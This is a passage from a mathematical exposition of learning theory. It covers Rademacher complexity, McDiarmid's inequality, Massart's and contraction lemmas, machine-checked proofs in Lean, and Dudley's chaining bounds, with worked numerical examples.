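where $c$ measures how spread out the inputs are. Compared with the usual $\sqrt{\log|H|/n}$, the middle term is smaller once $s$ exceeds $\sqrt{c/q}$, a weak requirement when there are many features.

Applying this theorem to a cover of an infinite class does not work, as von Berg and colleagues show with a small example. Let the score be $w\tanh(x)$ with $w$ between $-1$ and 1, and let the classifier report its sign. The weights $\varepsilon/2$ and $-\varepsilon/2$ are only $\varepsilon$ apart and give almost equal scores, but the two classifiers disagree at every $x$ except 0. Class stability does not help, because each classifier changes its answer at just one point. The covering argument fails here even though generalisation does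 not, since the class has only three members. All positive weights give one classifier, all negative weights give another, and $w=0$ gives the constant classifier.

The extended theorem adds two assumptions. First, the classifier must be the sign of a score $g_w(x)$ between $-1$ and $1$, with the $p$ parameters $w$ drawn from a set of diameter at most $W$. The score must be Lipschitz in the input, with constant at most $\Lambda$, and in the parameters, with $\|g_w-g_{w'}\|_\infty\le J\|w-w'\|$. Second, the average size of the score, $\mathbb{E}|g_w(X)|$, must exceed a fixed $m>0$ for every member of the class. This average is a margin on the output side. Bounding it from below excludes the weights near 0 that caused the trouble with $w\tanh(x)$. The assumption is weaker than requiring a minimum margin, since individual inputs may still have scores arbitrarily close to 0.

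The proof replaces the sign function by a ramp that rises in a straight line from $-1$ to 1 as the score goes from $-m/2$ to $m/2$. The ramp is Lipschitz in the parameters, so a cover of the parameter set, with at most $(1+60WJ/\eta)^p$ members, covers the ramped classifiers too. The difference between the sign and the ramp still needs a limit. The sign jumps at 0, but the absolute difference is a tent-shaped function of the score, equal to 1 at 0 and falling to 0 at $\pm m/2$. It has no jump, so the same cover handles it. Isoperimetry then shows that few inputs have scores under the tent. For $p\ge n$ and any $\eta>0$, the resulting bound is a constant times

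$$\max\Big\{\frac1{\sqrt n},\ \frac{\Lambda}{m}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p\log(1+60WJ/\eta)}{nq}},\ 2e^{-qm^2/(8c\Lambda^2)},\ \frac{J\eta}{m}\Big\}.$$

The second term contains the logarithm of the covering number in place of $\log|H|$, and the last term is the approximation error, which corresponds to $2\alpha$ in the one-scale bound. Both terms grow as the margin $m$ shrinks.

Von Berg and colleagues use these bounds to show that, when labels are noisy, a classifier whose training error is clearly below the best achievable risk must have low stability unless the number of parameters is of order $nq$. With only about $n$ parameters, it must be unstable.

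It is uncertain how much of this depends on the Lipschitz assumption. Von Berg and colleagues also trained networks with step-function activations on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The scores of such networks jump, so the infinite-class theorem does not cover them, but their measured stability still increased with network width. The researchers take this as a sign that the assumption is mainly technical. The experiment supports the link between size and stability, but the proof still needs a Lipschitz score, because without one a cover of the parameters gives no control over the classifiers between its points.

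## Rademacher complexity: measuring a class by how well it fits random signs

In the ghost-sample argument, fair coins decided which member of each pair belonged to the real sample, and the union bound then added up failure probabilities over all labellings. The union bound treats two labellings as separate risks even if they differ at only one point. Rademacher complexity avoids counting labellings by measuring how well the class fits random signs. A fair coin gives each sample point a sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the largest average of sign times function value that any function in the class reaches on the sample, averaged over the coin flips. It requires no choice of scale and applies to real-valued losses as well as to classifiers.

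### Definition and extreme cases

Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of real-valued functions and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ a sample. Rademacher signs, named after the mathematician Hans Rademacher, are independent random variables $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ that equal $+1$ or $-1$ with probability $1/2$ each. The empirical Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal F$ on the sample is

$$\hat R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(z_i),$$

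where $\mathbb{E}_\sigma$ averages over the signs only. The expected Rademacher complexity $R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}\,\hat R_n(\mathcal F)$ averages over samples as well, so it depends on the population $D$.

The signs split the sample at random into two groups, and the sum compares the behaviour of $f$ on them. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, motivate the definition by noting that if some function errs much more often on one random half of the data than on the other, its error on a sample is a poor guide to its error elsewhere. For classifiers with outputs $\pm1$, the average of $\sigma_if(z_i)$ is 1 minus twice the error rate of $f$ when the signs serve as labels. A class therefore has high complexity if it can fit random labels with few errors.

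A single function has complexity 0, because the function cannot depend on the signs and each sign has mean 0. A class of $\pm1$ classifiers that produces every sign pattern on the sample has complexity 1, because some function always matches all the signs. For losses with values 0 and 1, the maximum is $1/2$, since the best function has loss 1 exactly where the sign is positive. A class with just the two constant functions $1$ and $-1$ can match only the majority sign, so its complexity is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, or 0.008 for $n=10{,}000$.

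Some simple rules follow from the definition. Adding the same fixed function to every member of the class leaves the complexity unchanged, because that function's contribution has mean 0. Multiplying every member by $c$ multiplies the complexity by $|c|$. Including all weighted averages of members in the class also leaves the complexity unchanged, because an average cannot correlate with the signs better than its best member does. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, point out that this last rule helps with voting methods, which combine many simple classifiers.

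### McDiarmid's inequality

The quantity to bound is the largest gap in the class,

$$\Phi=\sup_{h\in H}\big[L(h)-\hat L(h)\big].$$

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to $\Phi$, which is not an average of independent terms. McDiarmid's inequality covers any function $g(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ of independent variables that no single variable can change by much. If replacing $z_i$ alone changes $g$ by at most $c_i$, then for every $t>0$

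$$P(g-\mathbb{E}g\ge t)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\Big).$$

Sutherland's lecture notes *Rademacher Complexity* prove it by revealing the sample one example at a time. Let $G_k$ be the mean of $g$ given $z_1,\dots,z_k$, with the remaining examples still random. Then $G_0=\mathbb{E}g$ and $G_n=g$. Given the first $k-1$ examples, $G_k$ depends only on $z_k$, has mean $G_{k-1}$ and stays within an interval of length $c_k$. The lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality, rescaled to this interval, gives

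$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(G_k-G_{k-1})}\,\big|\,z_1,\dots,z_{k-1}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2c_k^2/8}.$$

Applying this from $k=n$ down to $k=1$ yields $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(g-\mathbb{E}g)}\le e^{\lambda^2\sum_i c_i^2/8}$. Markov's inequality with $\lambda=4t/\sum_ic_i^2$ completes the proof.

If the loss lies in $[0,1]$, replacing one example changes every $\hat L(h)$ by at most $1/n$, so it also changes $\Phi$ by at most $1/n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

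$$\Phi\le\mathbb{E}\Phi+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 0.012, however large $H$ is. The richness of the class matters only through the mean $\mathbb{E}\Phi$.

### From the mean gap to random signs

The mean still involves the unknown risk $L(h)$. As before, let $z_1',\dots,z_n'$ be a ghost sample with averages $\hat L'(h)$. For each $h$, the risk is the mean of $\hat L'(h)$ over ghost samples. The largest of several means is at most the mean of the largest, so

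$$\mathbb{E}\Phi\le\mathbb{E}\sup_{h\in H}\big[\hat L'(h)-\hat L(h)\big]=\mathbb{E}\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell(h,z_i')-\ell(h,z_i)\big].$$

Exchanging $z_i$ and $z_i'$ reverses the sign of the $i$-th term for all $h$ at once and, as in the earlier ghost-sample argument, changes no probability. We may therefore multiply each term by $\sigma_i$ and average over the signs. This step is symmetrisation. Maximising the two parts of the sum separately can only increase the result, which gives

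$$\mathbb{E}\Phi\le\mathbb{E}\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\ell(h,z_i')+\mathbb{E}\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(-\sigma_i)\ell(h,z_i)=2R_n(\ell\circ H).$$

Here $\ell\circ H$ is the class of losses $z\mapsto\ell(h,z)$, and the two terms are equal because $-\sigma_i$ is also a fair random sign. Together with McDiarmid's inequality, this proves the main bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h\in H$ satisfies

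$$L(h)-\hat L(h)\le2R_n(\ell\circ H)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The same argument bounds $\hat L(h)-L(h)$. For both directions at once, $\log(2/\delta)$ replaces $\log(1/\delta)$.

For a single function, the complexity term vanishes, leaving the one-sided Hoeffding bound. The class of all functions includes lookup tables, so $2R_n$ is 1 if inputs never repeat, and the bound is rightly vacuous.

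The bound uses the Rademacher complexity of the losses. In *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, Mohri relates this to the complexity of the classifiers when outputs and labels are $\pm1$. The zero-one loss is then $(1-y\,h(x))/2$. The constant $1/2$ adds nothing to the complexity, and a random sign multiplied by a label is still a random sign. Hence $R_n(\ell\circ H)=R_n(H)/2$, and the complexity term in the main bound is $R_n(H)$.

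### Computing the bound from the data

The expected complexity depends on the unknown $D$, but the empirical complexity depends only on the sample. Replacing one example changes $\hat R_n(\ell\circ H)$ by at most $1/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality also limits its distance from $R_n(\ell\circ H)$. Allowing each of the two applications a failure probability of $\delta/2$ gives, for every $h\in H$,

$$L(h)-\hat L(h)\le2\hat R_n(\ell\circ H)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

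One of the three square roots comes from $\Phi$, and the other two come from estimating $R_n$, because the bound doubles the estimation error. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 0.041 instead of 0.012.

For $\pm1$ classifiers, $\hat R_n(H)$ can be estimated by replacing the labels with coin flips and finding the classifier in $H$ with the fewest errors. If the lowest error rate averages 45% over many repetitions, then $\hat R_n(H)=1-2\times0.45=0.10$, which is the complexity term in the bound. Even a single set of signs gives a good estimate. By a result of Bartlett and Mendelson, for functions with values in $[-1,1]$ and $n=10{,}000$, the best correlation with one random set of signs lies within 0.027 of its mean with 95% probability.

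Computing the complexity requires finding the classifier that best fits each set of random signs. As Mohri notes, each search is a separate empirical risk minimisation problem, which is typically hard to solve exactly. A search that stops at a suboptimal classifier underestimates the complexity, so its result is not a valid upper bound. In most applications, researchers therefore derive an upper bound by hand.

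### Massart's lemma and the finite-class rate

For finite classes, such a bound comes from Massart's lemma. Let $A$ be a set of $N$ vectors in $\mathbb{R}^n$, each of length at most $r$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\max_{a\in A}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ia_i\le\frac{r\sqrt{2\log N}}{n}.$$

To prove it, write $M$ for the maximum of $\sum_i\sigma_ia_i$ over $A$ and take any $\lambda>0$. The exponential function is convex, so $e^{\lambda\mathbb{E}M}\le\mathbb{E}e^{\lambda M}$ by Jensen's inequality. The largest of $N$ positive numbers is at most their sum, so

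$$e^{\lambda\mathbb{E}M}\le\sum_{a\in A}\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\sigma_ia_i}\le N e^{\lambda^2r^2/2}.$$

The last inequality follows from Hoeffding's lemma, since $\sigma_ia_i$ has mean 0 and lies in an interval of length $2|a_i|$. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}M\le\log N/\lambda+\lambda r^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log N}/r$, where it equals $r\sqrt{2\log N}$. Dividing by $n$ proves the lemma.

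With losses in $[0,1]$, every function in a finite class gives a vector of $n$ losses with length at most $\sqrt n$. So $R_n(\ell\circ H)\le\sqrt{2\log|H|/n}$, and the main bound becomes

$$L(h)-\hat L(h)\le4\sqrt{\frac{\log|H|}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The direct union bound for the same one-sided gap is $\sqrt{(\log|H|+\log(1/\delta))/(2n)}$. Both bounds grow as $\sqrt{\log|H|/n}$, but the Rademacher bound's leading term is four times as large. For a million classifiers, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the Rademacher bound is 0.117 and the union bound is 0.029. The Binghamton University lecture chapter *Rademacher Complexity* makes a similar comparison as a sanity check, and also finds that the Rademacher bound has the same rate with a worse constant.

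Subtracting $1/2$ from every loss removes one factor of 2, because it leaves the complexity unchanged but halves the largest possible length, to $\sqrt n/2$. Massart's lemma then bounds the complexity by $\sqrt{\log|H|/(2n)}$, and the bound for the million classifiers falls to 0.065. The remaining factor of 2 comes from symmetrisation, which maximises over the real and ghost samples separately.

The Rademacher route has a clear advantage for infinite classes. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that Massart's lemma holds for any fixed sample, while symmetrisation involves an average over samples. After symmetrisation, we can therefore count only the distinct loss vectors on the sample. A class of classifiers has at most $\Gamma_H(n)$ of these, so the complexity term is at most $\sqrt{2\log\Gamma_H(n)/n}$. For linear classifiers with ten features and a threshold, this gives a bound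 of 0.14 at $n=10{,}000$, half the earlier 0.28. For threshold functions on the line, the bound falls from 0.10 to 0.055.

A direct calculation for thresholds gives a still better bound. If the sample is sorted from smallest to largest, a threshold function equals 1 on the first $k$ points for some $k$, so its correlation with the random signs is the sum of the first $k$ signs, divided by $n$. That sum is the position of a random walk after $k$ steps, so the supremum over thresholds is the highest point of the walk within $n$ steps, divided by $n$. By the reflection principle for random walks, the mean of this maximum is at most the mean distance from the origin after $n$ steps, which is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. The complexity is therefore at most about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}=0.008$. Under the zero-one loss, labels only reverse some of the signs, so the losses have the same complexity as the threshold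 functions. The resulting bound is 0.028 and no longer contains the factor $\log n$.

Massart's lemma does not capture this because, like the union bound, it does not account for how close the vectors in $A$ are to each other. For general classes, Dudley's entropy integral accounts for this closeness using covers at many scales.

### The contraction lemma for Lipschitz losses

The main bound involves the complexity of the losses, but the complexity of the predictors is usually easier to calculate. The contraction lemma connects the two. Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ be functions of one real variable, each $\Lambda$-Lipschitz. For any class $\mathcal F$ of real-valued functions and any fixed sample,

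$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\phi_i(f(x_i))\le\Lambda\,\hat R_n(\mathcal F).$$

In applications, $\phi_i(u)$ is the loss of the prediction $u$ when the label is $y_i$, which is why the functions may differ between examples.

The proof removes one $\phi_i$ at a time. It is enough to treat $\Lambda=1$, since dividing every $\phi_i$ by $\Lambda$ reduces the general case to this one. Fix all signs except $\sigma_1$, and let $U(f)$ be the sum of the other terms. Averaging over $\sigma_1=\pm1$ gives

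$$\frac12\sup_{f,f'\in\mathcal F}\big[\phi_1(f(x_1))-\phi_1(f'(x_1))+U(f)+U(f')\big].$$

The difference between the $\phi_1$ values is at most $|f(x_1)-f'(x_1)|$. Exchanging $f$ and $f'$ does not change $U(f)+U(f')$, so we may assume $f(x_1)\ge f'(x_1)$ and drop the absolute value. This leaves the same expression without $\phi_1$. Repeating this for the other examples proves the lemma.

The lemma requires a Lipschitz loss and a single real number as the prediction. The zero-one loss of a real-valued score fails the first requirement because it jumps at 0. The lemma also depends on how Rademacher complexity is defined. Bartlett and Mendelson's definition has an absolute value around the sum and a factor of 2. Their version of the lemma needs $\phi(0)=0$ and has an additional factor of 2. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, notes that this additional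 factor is necessary only with the absolute value. Recent papers sometimes leave the constant unspecified. For example, *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) applies the lemma to a 1-Lipschitz loss in $[0,1]$ with a constant that depends on the convention.

### Linear functions in any dimension

Consider the functions $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|\le B$, on inputs of length at most $R$. Here $R$ without a subscript is a length. For given signs, the best $w$ has length $B$ and points in the direction of $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, so

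$$\hat R_n=\frac Bn\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|^2}=\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first inequality holds because a mean is at most the square root of the mean square. In the expanded square, each cross term contains $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ with $i\ne j$, which has mean 0, so only the squared lengths remain. The bound $BR/\sqrt n$ holds on every sample, so it also holds for $R_n$.

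For $B=R=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and a 1-Lipschitz loss with values in $[0,1]$, the contraction lemma gives $R_n(\ell\circ H)\le0.01$. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the gap is $0.02+0.012=0.032$.

The number of features does not appear in this bound. The lender's forecasters from the covering argument used 100 features, weight vectors of length at most 10 and records of length at most 4. Their loss is $1/4$-Lipschitz in $w\cdot x$, so for a million loans $R_n(\ell\circ H)\le\frac14\cdot10\cdot4/1000=0.01$. The two-sided bound is 0.021, slightly better than the best covering bound of 0.024. With 10,000 features and the same limits on length, the covering bound rises to 0.21 even at the best scale, while the Rademacher bound stays at 0.021. The calculation also works in spaces with infinitely many coordinates, where no finite set of points covers the unit ball at a small radius. Bandeira and colleagues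 use this for kernel methods, which can implicitly give each input infinitely many features.

The bound can still depend on dimension through $R$. If each of $d$ features is typically around 1 in size, a record has length about $\sqrt d$, so the bound grows with $d$. For such data, it is better to require that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most $B$. If every feature lies in $[-1,1]$, the weight vector that best fits the random signs puts all its weight on one feature, with a positive or negative sign, so there are only $2d$ candidates. Massart's lemma then gives a complexity of at most $B\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$. For a million features, $B=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, this bound is 0.054.

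For the error rate of a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, we can replace the zero-one loss with a ramp. Let the ramp loss be 1 when $y\,w\cdot x\le0$, and let it fall in a straight line to 0 at $y\,w\cdot x=\gamma$. It is never below the zero-one loss, and it is $1/\gamma$-Lipschitz. Bandeira and colleagues deduce that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ of length at most $B$ satisfies

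$$P(y\,w\cdot x\le0)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\text{ramp}(y_i\,w\cdot x_i)+\frac{2BR}{\gamma\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $B=R=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the middle term is 0.04 for a margin $\gamma$ of 0.5, but 0.4 for a margin of 0.05. A smaller margin lowers the average ramp loss on the sample but raises the middle term. The last term, taken from the bound that uses empirical complexity, is 0.041 at $\delta=0.05$. It can be reduced to 0.012, the value from the bound that uses expected complexity, because $BR/\sqrt n$ bounds the expected complexity too.

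### Functions with vector outputs

An encoder outputs a vector, so the contraction lemma above does not apply when a loss or a head takes the whole representation as its input. Maurer proved a version for this case. Let the functions in $\mathcal F$ have values in $\mathbb{R}^K$, with coordinates $f_1,\dots,f_K$, and let each $\phi_i:\mathbb{R}^K\to\mathbb{R}$ be $\Lambda$-Lipschitz in the Euclidean distance. Write $\hat R_n(\phi\circ\mathcal F)$ for the empirical complexity of the composed functions, whose values on the sample are $\phi_i(f(x_i))$. Then

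$$\hat R_n(\phi\circ\mathcal F)\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\Lambda}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_{ik}f_k(x_i).$$

The right-hand side has an independent sign $\sigma_{ik}$ for every coordinate of every example. Maurer shows that no such inequality holds with a universal constant if the right-hand side instead uses one sign per example and the length of the vector $\sum_i\sigma_if(x_i)$. The functions $\phi_i$ must be fixed in advance, so the inequality covers a class of encoders with one given head, but not a supremum over heads.

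The right-hand side is at most $\sqrt2\,\Lambda$ times the sum of the empirical complexities of the $K$ coordinates. For linear encoders $x\mapsto Ax$, where the squared entries of the matrix $A$ add up to at most $B^2$, Maurer's calculation gives an upper bound of $\sqrt2\,\Lambda BR\sqrt{K/n}$ on the complexity after composition with $\phi_i$. If the credit bureau's encoder outputs two numbers ($K=2$), with $\Lambda=B=R=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the complexity is at most 0.02. For a loss in $[0,1]$, the bound on the gap is 0.052, compared with 0.032 for a single linear output. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) applies Maurer's inequality to functions of a representation in the same way.

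Some functions of a vector satisfy a stronger condition: they change by at most $\Lambda$ times the largest change in any one coordinate. The function that returns the largest coordinate, for example, satisfies this with $\Lambda = 1$. For such functions, Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *$\ell_{\infty}$ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, prove a bound of $\Lambda\sqrt K$ times the largest complexity of a single coordinate, up to logarithmic factors. Maurer's inequality can give a factor of $K$ instead. In $K$-means clustering, which groups data around $K$ centres, the new bound improves the rate from $K/\sqrt n$ to about $\sqrt{K/n}$.

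In exchange, their bound requires bounded outputs and uses the complexity of a coordinate on the worst possible sample, not the actual one. Their example shows why the actual sample is not enough. Divide the sample into $K$ equal blocks, and let coordinate $k$ be $\pm1$ on block $k$, with a sign that the function chooses, and 0 elsewhere. Each coordinate alone can fit noise in only one block, so its empirical complexity is low. The maximum of the coordinates can fit noise in every block, and its complexity is at least $K/\sqrt8$ times as large. On a sample made up entirely of block $k$, however, coordinate $k$ would have high complexity too, so the worst-case bound still holds.

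### Machine-checked proofs

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, wrote much of this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their library contains proofs of symmetrisation, McDiarmid's inequality and Massart's lemma. Its main theorem concerns functions with $|f|\le b$ and the largest absolute gap between sample and population averages. For every $\varepsilon\ge0$,

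$$P\Big(\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nf(z_i)-\mathbb{E}f(z)\Big|\ge2R_n(\mathcal F)+\varepsilon\Big)\le e^{-\varepsilon^2n/(2b^2)}.$$

Here $R_n$ includes an absolute value around the sum, so even a single function can have a small positive complexity. For losses in $[0,1]$, with $b=1$, the deviation term at $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$ is 0.024. This is twice the 0.012 above because the proof allows for a range from $-1$ to 1, which is twice as wide.

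The theorem also includes a condition to ensure measurability, which textbook proofs usually skip. A supremum over uncountably many functions need not be measurable, and then its probability is undefined. Sonoda and colleagues first prove the result for countable classes, then extend it to classes whose parameter space has a countable dense subset, provided that $f(z)$ varies continuously with the parameter for each $z$ and the space satisfies a mild topological condition. Under these assumptions, the supremum over the dense subset equals the supremum over the whole class. Linear functions with weights in a ball meet the conditions.

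The library also includes both bounds for linear functions and a version of Dudley's entropy integral. It lacks the contraction lemma, which the researchers list as future work. The 0.032 figure for a Lipschitz loss therefore uses one step that the library does not verify.

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, criticise the library for bounding the gap over the entire class, which gives loose rates. Their own Lean development, about 30,000 lines, supports localisation, which considers only functions close to the best one in the class. They use it to derive sharp rates for least-squares regression. They designed the proof strategies themselves, and AI agents wrote the formal proofs over about 500 hours of supervised work.

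## Chaining and the exact conditions for uniform convergence

Massart's lemma, applied to a finite cover, bounds the Rademacher complexity of an infinite class, but it does not account for how close the functions in the cover are to each other. Chaining uses this closeness by approximating each function in small steps through finer and finer covers. It improves the rate for many classes and is one of the tools used to establish the exact conditions for uniform convergence over infinite classes.

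### A bound from one cover

Fix a sample $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and measure the distance between two functions by their root-mean-square difference on it:

$$\|f-g\|_S=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Let $N_2(u)$ be the size of the smallest cover of $\mathcal F$ at scale $u$ in this distance, and suppose that $\|f\|_S\le c$ for every $f\in\mathcal F$. If $g$ is a representative within $\alpha$ of $f$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

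$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\big)\le\|f-g\|_S\le\alpha$$

for all signs. The representatives have norm at most $c+\alpha$, so Massart's lemma yields

$$\hat R_n(\mathcal F)\le\alpha+(c+\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{2\log N_2(\alpha)}{n}}.$$

The weakness is the factor $c+\alpha$, which stays near $c$ however small $\alpha$ is, even if thousands of representatives are nearly identical.

### Dudley's chaining argument

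The mathematician Richard Dudley introduced entropy integrals in 1967 to study Gaussian processes, and the same idea works for random signs. Let $\beta_j=2^{-j}c$, and let $T_j$ be a smallest cover at scale $\beta_j$. For each $f$, choose $f_j\in T_j$ within $\beta_j$ of $f$. At the coarsest scale, $T_0$ contains only the zero function, so $f_0=0$. Then

$$f=(f-f_N)+\sum_{j=1}^N(f_j-f_{j-1}).$$

By the triangle inequality, the link $f_j-f_{j-1}$ has norm at most $\beta_j+\beta_{j-1}=3\beta_j$. At most $|T_j|\,|T_{j-1}|\le N_2(\beta_j)^2$ different links exist at level $j$. Massart's lemma therefore bounds the complexity of these links by $6\beta_j\sqrt{\log N_2(\beta_j)/n}$. Finer levels have more links, but the links are shorter, and the number enters only through the square root of its logarithm. The remainder $f-f_N$ adds at most $\beta_N$, so

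$$\hat R_n(\mathcal F)\le\beta_N+6\sum_{j=1}^N\beta_j\sqrt{\frac{\log N_2(\beta_j)}{n}}.$$

To turn the sum into an integral, write $\beta_j=2(\beta_j-\beta_{j+1})$. Since $N_2(u)$ does not increase with $u$, the $j$-th term is at most $12/\sqrt n$ times the integral of $\sqrt{\log N_2(u)}$ from $\beta_{j+1}$ to $\beta_j$. For a cutoff $\alpha<c/4$, stop at the last level with $\beta_N>2\alpha$. Then $\beta_N\le4\alpha$ and $\beta_{N+1}>\alpha$, which gives the truncated form of Dudley's bound:

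$$\hat R_n(\mathcal F)\le\inf_{0<\alpha\le c/2}\Big\{4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^{c/2}\sqrt{\log N_2(u)}\,du\Big\}.$$

For $\alpha\ge c/4$ the inequality is trivial, because the complexity never exceeds $c$. The cutoff matters for large classes, whose integral diverges at 0.

The Lean library of Sonoda and colleagues contains a proof of this bound with the constants 4 and 12. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) has 10 in place of 12, but its proof mistakenly bounds the squared norm of a link by $6\beta_j^2$, where the inequality it uses gives $10\beta_j^2$. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) applies the truncated bound to neural networks. Its constants look different only because it does not divide distances by $\sqrt n$.

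### Removing the logarithm for VC classes

For classifiers with values 0 and 1, the squared distance $\|f-g\|_S^2$ is the share of sample points on which $f$ and $g$ disagree. Haussler's lemma therefore gives, for a class of VC dimension $v$ and some constant $K$,

$$\log N_2(u)\le v\big(K+2\log(1/u)\big).$$

The square root of the right-hand side has a finite integral down to $u=0$, so we can let $\alpha$ go to 0. The complexity is then at most a constant times $\sqrt{v/n}$, without the factor $\sqrt{\log n}$ that came from Sauer's lemma.

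On the order of $(v+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples are therefore enough to bring all gaps below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. Alon and colleagues credit this result to the combined work of Dudley, Haussler and Michel Talagrand, and note that it is optimal in the worst case.

Chaining improves the rate, but at ordinary sample sizes it gives a larger bound than counting labellings. With the constants above and those in Haussler's lemma, the complexity term $2\hat R_n$ for the zero-one loss is about $16\sqrt{v/n}$ at best. For the linear classifier with $v=11$ and $n=10{,}000$, this is 0.53, while counting labellings gives 0.13. The chaining bound becomes smaller only when $n$ is about $10^{54}$ times $v$.

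### Classes with polynomial entropy

The entropy of a class at scale $u$ is the logarithm of its covering number at that scale. As $u$ shrinks, the entropy of a VC class grows only like $\log(1/u)$, but for many classes of real-valued functions it grows like $u^{-p}$ for some $p>0$. In the second case, the one-cover bound is $\alpha+\alpha^{-p/2}/\sqrt n$, ignoring constants. Choosing $\alpha=n^{-1/(2+p)}$ makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of order $n^{-1/(2+p)}$.

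With chaining, the rate depends on the integral of $u^{-p/2}$ near 0. For $p<2$ the integral converges, so the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, the same as for a finite class. For $p=2$ the integral from $\alpha$ grows like $\log(1/\alpha)$ as $\alpha$ shrinks, and the rate is $n^{-1/2}\log n$. For $p>2$ it grows like $\alpha^{1-p/2}$. Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\alpha^{1-p/2}/\sqrt n$ gives $\alpha=n^{-1/p}$, which is the rate.

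| Entropy exponent $p$ | Rate with one cover | Rate with chaining | Data needed to halve the one-cover bound | Data needed to halve the chaining bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 8 times | 4 times |
| 2 | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/2}\log n$ | 16 times | slightly over 4 times |
| 4 | $n^{-1/6}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | 64 times | 16 times |
| 10 | $n^{-1/12}$ | $n^{-1/10}$ | 4,096 times | 1,024 times |

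Logarithmic factors in the entropy change the bound little. In a calculation for $p>2$ in *Local Rademacher Complexity Bounds based on Covering Numbers* (2015), the term for level $k$ has an extra factor of $k+3$. Stopping the chain at scale $n^{-1/p}$ then gives a bound of order $n^{-1/p}\log n$.

### Lipschitz functions in $m$ dimensions

Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all functions from $[0,1]^m$ to $[0,1]$ that are 1-Lipschitz with respect to the largest coordinate difference. These functions matter for fair representations because they are often used as test functions for comparing two groups.

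To cover this class at scale $\alpha=1/k$, we divide the cube into $k^m$ cells of side $\alpha$ and approximate $f$ on each cell by its value at the centre, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\alpha$. Rounding changes the value by at most $\alpha/2$, and $f$ varies by at most $\alpha/2$ between the centre and any other point of the cell, so the error is at most $\alpha$.

We visit the cells along a path on which each cell touches the one before it. The values of $f$ at neighbouring centres differ by at most $\alpha$, so the rounded value can only stay the same or move one step up or down. With at most $k+2$ choices for the first cell and three for each later cell, the entropy is at most $k^m\log3+\log(k+2)$. This grows like $\alpha^{-m}$, so $p=m$.

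Chaining therefore gives the rate $n^{-1/2}$ for $m=1$, $n^{-1/2}\log n$ for $m=2$ and $n^{-1/m}$ for $m\ge3$. The following example shows that no other method can improve the exponent for $m\ge3$. Take a uniform population on the cube, and let $f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest sample point. This function is 1-Lipschitz and has sample average 0. Let $r=\frac12(2n)^{-1/m}$. Cubes of side $2r$ around the $n$ sample points have total volume at most $n(2r)^m=1/2$. At least half of the population is therefore at a distance of at least $r$ from the sample, so the population average of $f$ is at least $r/2$. In ten dimensions, this means that for every sample of 10,000 points, some 1-Lipschitz function has a gap of at least 0.093 between its population and sample averages. For every sample of a million points, the gap is still at least 0.059 for some such function.

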